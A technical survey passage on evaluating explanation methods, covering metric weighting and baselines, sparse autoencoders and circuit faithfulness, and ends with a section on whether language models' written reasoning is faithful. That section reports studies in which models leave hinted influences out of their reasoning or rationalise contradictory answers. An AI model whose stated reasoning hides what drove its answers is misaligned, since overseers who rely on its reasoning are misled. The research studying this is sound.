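If every metric has one vote, B wins five to four, although its explainer never uses the model. Dropping entropy, which nearly duplicates the Gini index, leaves them tied at four each. If each axis has one vote instead, B wins again, because it wins robustness and complexity while A wins only trustworthiness and the other two axes are ties. If trustworthiness has weight w and the other four axes share the rest equally, A wins only when w is more than one third. The scores don't determine whether w should be 0.2 or 0.5, so the winner depends on the evaluator's choice of weights.

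Averaging the scores themselves is no safer. Metrics have different units, so researchers commonly rescale each one to run from 0 for the worst explanation to 1 for the best. With infidelity and the Gini index as the only metrics, A gets 1 and 0 and B gets 0 and 1, so both average 0.5. Now add the inflated explanation (30, 20, 5, 5), whose infidelity is 271.25. B's infidelity is small by comparison and rescales to 0.99, so B's average rises to almost 1 while A's stays at 0.5. This happens even though A and B haven't changed, and the added explanation is worse than both on infidelity and no better on sparseness.

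Klein and colleagues use medians and ranks to limit such distortions. For each metric, they take an explainer's median score on every combination of dataset and network, average these medians, and rank the explainers. They then report the mean and median of each explainer's ranks, along with the standard deviation to show how far the metrics disagree. In the example above, ranking reduces the distortion but does not remove it. A and B both have a mean rank of 1.5 before the inflated explanation is added. Afterwards, A's mean rank is 1.75 because it ties with the inflated explanation on the Gini index, while B's is still 1.5.

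Using ranks also doesn't solve the weighting problem, because every metric in a group counts equally, even if several are near copies. Three of LATEC's six robustness metrics are the relative stability measures, so they make up half of the robustness score even though they gave almost identical ranks on images. If we average those three first and count them as one metric, expected gradients still comes first, but guided backpropagation rises from seventh to second and integrated gradients from ninth to third. Adding metrics therefore doesn't automatically make a benchmark more balanced, since someone still has to decide which are duplicates.

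Setting a minimum requirement for a metric, as Subhash and colleagues do for faithfulness, often works better than weighting it. A developer could first reject any explainer whose output stays the same when all the model's weights are randomized, then any whose infidelity is too high, and compare only the rest on stability and length. B would fail at the first step. The developer still has to choose the limits, but an explainer that ignores the model can no longer make up for it with a perfect sparseness score.

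### Settings that change the winner

A tester can also change which explanation wins without changing the weights. A has the lower infidelity in the table, where features are removed one at a time. The tester could instead remove the three highest-ranked features together. Both explanations rank x1 and x2 highest and tie the other two, so the test removes x1, x2 and either x3 or x4, and the output falls from 6 to 0. A predicts a fall of 5.5, so its infidelity is 0.25. B predicts a fall of 6, so its infidelity is 0. B, the worse explanation, now wins because of a choice that could look like a minor detail in a paper.

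In an experiment by Tomsett and colleagues on real networks, the choice of filling was enough to determine whether gradient × input or DeepSHAP scored better. Stassin and colleagues ranked explainers with six faithfulness metrics and four baselines (filling with black, white, random or uniform values). Changing the baseline noticeably changed the rankings from every metric except the patch version of pixel flipping, where τ stayed above 0.85. For pixel flipping and monotonicity, τ between two baselines was sometimes below 0.2. The baseline also affected how metrics related to each other. The τ between monotonicity and pixel flipping was −0.67 with white and −0.01 with uniform values.

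Six metrics and four baselines already give 24 results to choose from. A researcher who wants to promote a new explainer has a good chance of finding some combination in which it scores best. They may do this without meaning to mislead, by trying settings until the results "look sensible".

Choosing the settings before scoring any explainer prevents evaluators from deliberately picking settings that favour one. *DocXEval* chooses its baseline this way. It replaces a random 10%, 25%, 40% or 80% of the features with each candidate baseline and keeps the one that reduces the model's performance least. The reasoning is that every baseline removes information, so any extra loss probably comes from inputs that look strange to the model. However, a baseline that leaves some of the information in place would also do well on this test, so the test may not select the best baseline.

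### Explainers optimised for a metric

Decker and colleagues build an explainer to suit a metric, such as infidelity or average sensitivity. They combine the attributions of several explainers into a weighted average and choose the weights that give the best score on that metric. The weights are non-negative, add up to 1 and are computed separately for each prediction.

For a broad class of metrics based on squared errors, the error of a combination of explanations provably equals the weighted average of their individual errors minus a term for how much the explanations differ. In the running example, the equal mixture of A and B is (4, 1.5, 0.25, 0.25). Its infidelity, with one feature removed at a time, is 0.59. The average infidelity of A and B is 0.94, and the difference of 0.34 is the part that cancels because the errors of A and B differ in direction. The mixture's infidelity is lower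 than that average but much higher than A's, which is 0.125. Infidelity is lowest when A gets all the weight.

Optimising for average sensitivity would put all the weight on B, whose sensitivity is zero. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees only a better score on the chosen metric, and the explanation itself may be no better.

In the experiments, combinations optimised for average sensitivity were more stable than any of the seven original explainers on all five networks. On VGG-16, the combination's average sensitivity was 0.424, compared with 0.515 for guided backpropagation, the best single explainer. This confirms that the optimisation works, but the comparison scored the combinations on the same metric that had set their weights, or on max-sensitivity, which usually gives a similar ranking.

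A fairer test of a combination uses a metric that its weights were not chosen to optimise. The same results include combinations whose weights were chosen to reduce infidelity. On four of the five networks, these were less stable than a plain average of the explanations (0.644 against 0.596 on VGG-16), so improving one property did not automatically improve another. Anyone who optimises for a metric should also report at least one other metric of the same property that uses different perturbations, and metrics of the properties that might have suffered.

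### Reporting a comparison

The easiest safeguard is to include controls such as a random heatmap, an edge detector and a constant heatmap, which take almost no time to compute. If a faithfulness metric ranks any of them above real explainers, testers should find out why before relying on it. For other axes, they have to work out what each control should score. A constant heatmap should get a perfect score for stability, as it did on max-sensitivity in the results of Stassin and colleagues. But the local Lipschitz estimate also rated the edge detector as one of the most stable explainers. They had not expected this, since small changes to a picture can create new edges. A random heatmap does well on the randomisation test, so when an explainer scores well there, testers should also check that it gives the same result on repeated runs.

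A reader can only repeat or challenge a result if the paper gives its settings. For a removal metric, these include the baseline, the number of features removed at a time, the order of removal, and how the ranking treats negative attributions. The treatment of negative attributions alone accounted for part of the reversal that Tomsett and colleagues found. They also want anyone who proposes a new metric to compare it with existing ones, test its variants and look for ways to game it.

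Reporting each metric's scores separately helps, as does testing whether the differences between explainers are larger than chance would produce. In *DocXEval*, KernelSHAP ranked above integrated gradients on completeness, but the difference was not statistically significant. If another metric ranks two such explainers in the opposite order, the metrics may not really disagree.

Averaging ranks across metrics hides real disagreements between them. On images in LATEC, an explainer that combines attention weights with relevance propagation ranked first on both pixel flipping and ROAD, but 16th of 17 on faithfulness correlation. Its average rank is middling, and an explainer that is mediocre on every metric could have the same one. A developer who sees the separate ranks might still use this explainer to show people where to look first, but not to tell them how much each region contributed.

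## The same axes applied to language models

An attribution for a language model scores the words of the prompt, but researchers also use other kinds of explanation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the model's internal activity as a short list of active features, such as one for legal terminology. A circuit is a subset of the model's components that supposedly performs a task. Written reasoning is the text a model produces before its answer, which readers often take as an account of how the model reached that answer. None of these score input features, so the metrics need adapting. A tester has to decide, for example, what it means to remove part of a circuit, or when two autoencoders have found the same feature.

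### Sparsity against fidelity

For each token (a word or part of a word), every layer of a language model produces a vector h, often thousands of numbers long. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated concepts. An SAE is a small network that re-expresses the vector:

z = σ(W h + b), ĥ = D z + c

Here z holds the feature activations, often tens of thousands of them, and σ sets most of them to zero. Each column of D is one feature's direction, so the reconstruction ĥ is a weighted sum of the directions of the active features, plus a constant. Training brings ĥ close to h while keeping few features active.

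More active features make the reconstruction more accurate but the list longer. The usual measure of length is L0, the number of active features per token. A common measure of accuracy is

loss recovered = (H* − H0) / (H − H0)

where H is the model's error in predicting the next token, H* is the error after the tester replaces h with ĥ, and H0 is the error after replacing h with zeros. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The zero baseline can flatter a mediocre one, because it does so much damage. If H is 2, H0 is 10 and H* is 2.4, the score is 0.95, although the reconstruction has raised the model's error by a fifth.

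In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue that a good trade-off between sparsity and fidelity is necessary but not sufficient for an SAE to explain a model. With unlimited features, an SAE could give every activation vector its own feature. It would then reconstruct perfectly with one active feature per token, but we would learn nothing about the model from it. Sparsity can also distort the features. A feature for words starting with S may fire on 95% of those words and miss the rest, because a more specific feature already covers the missed words and activating both would reduce sparsity.

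Karvonen and colleagues scored more than 200 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of seven types on eight metrics. One metric, sparse probing, tests whether a single feature can identify a concept such as sentiment. Another tests whether editing features can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it gives for Parisians. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and specific features together, did best on five of the eight metrics, mostly with 40 to 200 active features, but two other types had a better trade-off between sparsity and fidelity. They suggest 50 to 150 active features as a compromise, and chose not to combine the metrics into one score.

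### Features found in untrained models

One of the eight metrics is automated interpretability. A language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a short description of the feature. A language model judge then uses the description to predict which other passages activate the feature, and the score depends on how often its predictions are right.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used this metric in a version of the model randomisation test. They trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. On the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. But scores fell almost to chance when fresh noise replaced the model's representation of each word, and random weights scored relatively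 low on the smallest model.

Their examples suggest why random models do so well. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature fired on the word "trainers", whether it meant tennis coaches, medical devices or shoes. A judge given a description of such a feature can easily predict when it will fire. Even without training, the network's activations carry the identity of the input word, and the SAE recovers it correctly.

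The original randomisation test compared two heatmaps, whereas Heap and colleagues compared two scores. The features of a trained and a random model can be completely different and still be equally easy to describe. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the metric than against SAEs, and Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs miss what trained models learn. They did find that the spread of words activating each feature grew in later layers of trained models, while features in random models tended to activate on only one or a few words. But the spread was also high when noise replaced the words, so it does not measure abstraction by itself.

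*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model intact and made parts of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) random instead. The partly random SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72 on the Paris test).

The SAEs behind these headline figures were less random than they sound. In the version that generally came closest to a fully trained SAE, each feature's direction could turn by up to 37 degrees from its random start. Random directions in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a 37-degree turn leaves plenty of room for learning. With the directions fixed, the SAE reproduced only 0.58 of the variance, compared with 0.85 for a fully trained one, and its causal editing score fell to about 0.6.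 Its sparse probing score still matched the fully trained SAE's, at 0.70. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance, so a good probing score is especially weak evidence that training found meaningful features.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. All four types of SAE reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all frequent ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active, recovered 43%. The researchers present their results as a criticism of the metrics rather than a judgment on SAEs.

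### Features that recur across training runs

If an SAE finds the features a model really uses, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them too. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. Each feature in one SAE was paired with a feature in the other and counted as shared if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. For SAEs with 32,000 features on the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and across nine seeds about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in no other run. Many of the unshared features had good descriptions, so a feature can be easy to interpret and still depend on the seed.

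Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up a model's activity, not a complete list of its true features. But part of the disagreement between SAEs may come from how the features are counted. Suppose one SAE finds the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but no direction in one has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so the test would count no features as shared.

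In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. They trained 96 TopK SAEs and called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable. Unstable features from different runs had different directions but occupied much the same region of the space. Removing them did little harm to the model's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many of them as it did stable features. So individual unstable features seem to matter less than their number suggests.

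Feature stability depends heavily on the type of SAE. An older type, which uses a penalty to keep activations small, had 81% stable features with about the same number of features active, but it reproduced only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the newer type. A developer who chose by stability alone would pick the less accurate SAE.

Recurrence separated trained from random models, which automated interpretability had failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply. But neither recurrence nor its absence proves whether a feature is real. On Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, most SAEs missed the rare features. In GPT-2, the unstable features were also rarer, so some of them may be real features that SAEs rarely isolate.

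Whether using SAE features helps depends on the task. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) compared ways of finding where a model stores a variable that it uses in a task in *MIB*, a benchmark covering four tasks and five models. SAE features did no better than the model's raw neurons, and a method trained with labels did best. In SAEBench, however, SAEs beat raw activations on sparse probing.

### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

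In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". They identified a circuit of 26 attention heads, which move information between words, and judged the circuit by its faithfulness, completeness and minimality.

Later papers define these criteria in slightly different ways. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses

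faithfulness = [ m(C) − m(∅) ] / [ m(M) − m(∅) ]

completeness = [ m(M without C) − m(∅) ] / [ m(M) − m(∅) ]

where m(M) is the whole model's performance on the task. For m(C), the tester ablates everything outside the circuit C, which means replacing its activity with a reference value such as an average. For m(∅), the tester ablates everything. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a low completeness score is good. These criteria ask the same questions as sufficiency and comprehensiveness do for a list of words.

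If the four features of the running example are components and the reference value is zero, the circuit {x1, x2} has a faithfulness of 5/6 ≈ 0.83 and a completeness of 1/6 ≈ 0.17. Adding x3 leaves faithfulness unchanged but improves completeness to 0. A circuit is minimal if removing any component would make it invalid, so whether x3 belongs depends on whether faithfulness or completeness defines a valid circuit.

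Redundancy makes the conflict worse. If the model computes max(x1, x2) and both inputs are 1, then {x1} is perfectly faithful, but its completeness is 1, the worst value, because x2 alone gives the same output. The circuit {x1, x2} is complete but not minimal by the faithfulness standard. {x1} and {x2} are both faithful circuits, yet they share no inputs. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this circuit non-uniqueness. Where it occurs, two searches can return different circuits without either being wrong.

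"Minimal" has several meanings too. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four, including one in which removing any single component breaks the circuit and a stricter one in which removing any group of components does. If two components cancel each other, removing one changes the output but removing both does not, so a circuit that contains them can pass the first test and fail the second.

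### How the ablation changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices involved in testing a circuit. For example, a tester can ablate whole components or only the connections between them, and can do this at every word or only at some. The tester also chooses whether to replace the ablated activity with zeros, an average or the activity from another prompt. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination of choices. Wang and colleagues had specified their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads.

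Miller and colleagues report that seemingly insignificant changes of this kind often led to significantly different faithfulness scores. They argue that the ablation partly defines the task. Replacing activations with their average over similar prompts removes only the information that varies between those prompts. If every prompt mentions two people and a shop, the ablated components still supply that information, and the circuit only has to work out which name comes next. Setting those components to zero removes the shared information too, so the circuit has to supply all of it.

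The choice of formula can also determine whether a change of reference raises or lowers a circuit's score. Miller and colleagues describe a version that divides the circuit's score by the whole model's score without subtracting m(∅). For {x1, x2} and a zero reference, both versions give 0.83. If the reference value is 0.5 for every feature, the circuit's output rises from 5 to 5.25, and the simpler ratio rises to 0.88. But the fully ablated model now outputs 2.75, so the version that subtracts it falls to 0.77.

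The effect can be large in real models. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tests a set of 67 attention heads by replacing the output of all other heads at the last step of the task. When the replacements were averages over ordinary text, the model's margin in favour of the right answer fell from +1.13 to about −0.8 (in units of log-probability), so the set retained none of the behaviour. This does not necessarily refute the circuit, because ordinary text lacks the format of the task, and the averages may have removed information that the circuit was never meant to supply.

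### Circuits for other prompts

A circuit explains a task, not a single output, so a robustness test has to change the set of prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) separate three kinds of variation in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. A search may find a different circuit when it uses a new sample of prompts, it may find a different circuit when the prompts are rephrased, and one circuit may fit some prompts much better than others. Their search method reduces the first kind. They attribute the second to the model, which they find tends to use different circuits for differently worded prompts, and they consider the third largely harmless.

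If a model uses different circuits for rephrased prompts, a faithful explanation has to change with the wording, and penalising the change would be a mistake. But a circuit can also fail on new prompts because it was unfaithful even on the prompts used to find it. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a GPT-2 circuit found from sentences about two people had a faithfulness of −0.62 on sentences about three. Its faithfulness was only 0.07 on the two-person sentences, where a circuit found from three-person sentences scored −0.85. With scores this low, the comparison is weak evidence about whether the model uses different circuits.

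Mueller and colleagues' benchmark measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes instead of relying on one. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) describes its two summary scores, the area under the faithfulness curve and the area between the curve and 1. Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.5, 1.5 and 1 at three equally spaced sizes. Their average faithfulness is 1, the same as for a method that scores 1 at every size, but their average distance from 1 is 0.33 instead of 0. A circuit that outperforms the model therefore improves the first score but worsens the second, because it doesn't match the model.

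On this benchmark, the best methods either estimated each component's effect on the output or learned which components to keep. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition using the benchmark, combining several methods and dropping components with unstable effects worked especially well. Random circuits are a useful control, but they are easy to beat. All 75 circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) beat 100 random sets of connections of the same size.

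### Written reasoning and planted hints

A model may not have followed the steps in its written reasoning, even though that reasoning seems the easiest kind of explanation to read. One way to test this is to plant a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that the answer is B. If the model then switches to B, the tester checks whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 50 questions and mentions the hint on 20 of them, or 40%. If it would have switched on 10 of the 50 anyway, because its answers vary from run to run, the hint caused only 40 switches. The share of those 40 in which the model mentions the hint could be anywhere from 25% to 50%, depending on which switches were due to chance. Testers therefore need to run the model repeatedly without the hint.

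The kind of hint can affect results far more than this noise does. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, 445 logic puzzles with hints. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A test with equal numbers of each would give an overall rate of about 48%, which is far from the rate for either kind.

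One possible reason is that a harmful hint conflicts with the model's own working, so the model has to address it in the text, while a helpful hint agrees with the working and needs no comment. Leaving out the helpful hint is not unfaithful if the model would have solved the puzzle anyway, but it is a serious omission if the model needed the hint, because the text then presents the answer as the result of reasoning that did not produce it. Giving the model the same puzzles without hints would help to distinguish these cases.

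A hint test can show that written reasoning leaves out something that changed the answer, but not that the rest of the text is accurate. A model that mentioned every hint it saw would get a perfect score, even though mentioning a hint is not the same as relying on it. A high disclosure rate for planted hints also does not guarantee that a model will disclose influences that nobody planted.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests for unfaithful reasoning without planting biasing cues in the prompt. If a model answers yes both when asked whether X is larger than Y and when asked whether Y is larger than X, and gives a different argument each time, at least one argument is a rationalisation. The paper reports that models trained to reason at length are generally more faithful than others, but still not entirely faithful.

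Testers can also alter the reasoning itself by cutting it short or inserting a mistake. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the missing or corrupted steps. As with other removal tests, the altered text may be out-of-distribution. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites a more basic objection from Parcalabescu and Frank, who argue that existing tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how it works internally. But if a hint reliably changes the answer and the stated reasoning never mentions it, that reasoning is incomplete regardless of how the model works internally.

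### Axes that need new definitions

Of the five axes, trustworthiness applies most directly to SAEs and circuits, because a tester can replace part of the model's activity and measure the effect. The tester still has to choose a reference value to use as the replacement. Generalization applies to SAEs almost as well, once the tester has a rule for matching features between runs.

Robustness needs a new definition of distance between explanations. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) compares circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in either one. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 60 score 60/140 = 0.43. If the model has redundant components, a low score may mean only that it has several ways to do the task. Written reasoning is harder to compare, because two passages can describe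 the same steps without sharing a sentence, or differ by one "not" and contradict each other.

Complexity is easy to count but harder to interpret. An SAE with only 64 active features per token may still require the reader to learn the meanings of more than 100,000 features. The single-word features of a random network are among the easiest to understand, but they reflect nothing the network has learned.

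Objectiveness is the axis that changes most, because people can't mark in advance which internal features a model ought to use, the way they can mark the words in a film review that support a verdict. Written reasoning has the opposite problem, because language models learn from human text and so their reasoning tends to look plausible whether or not it is faithful.
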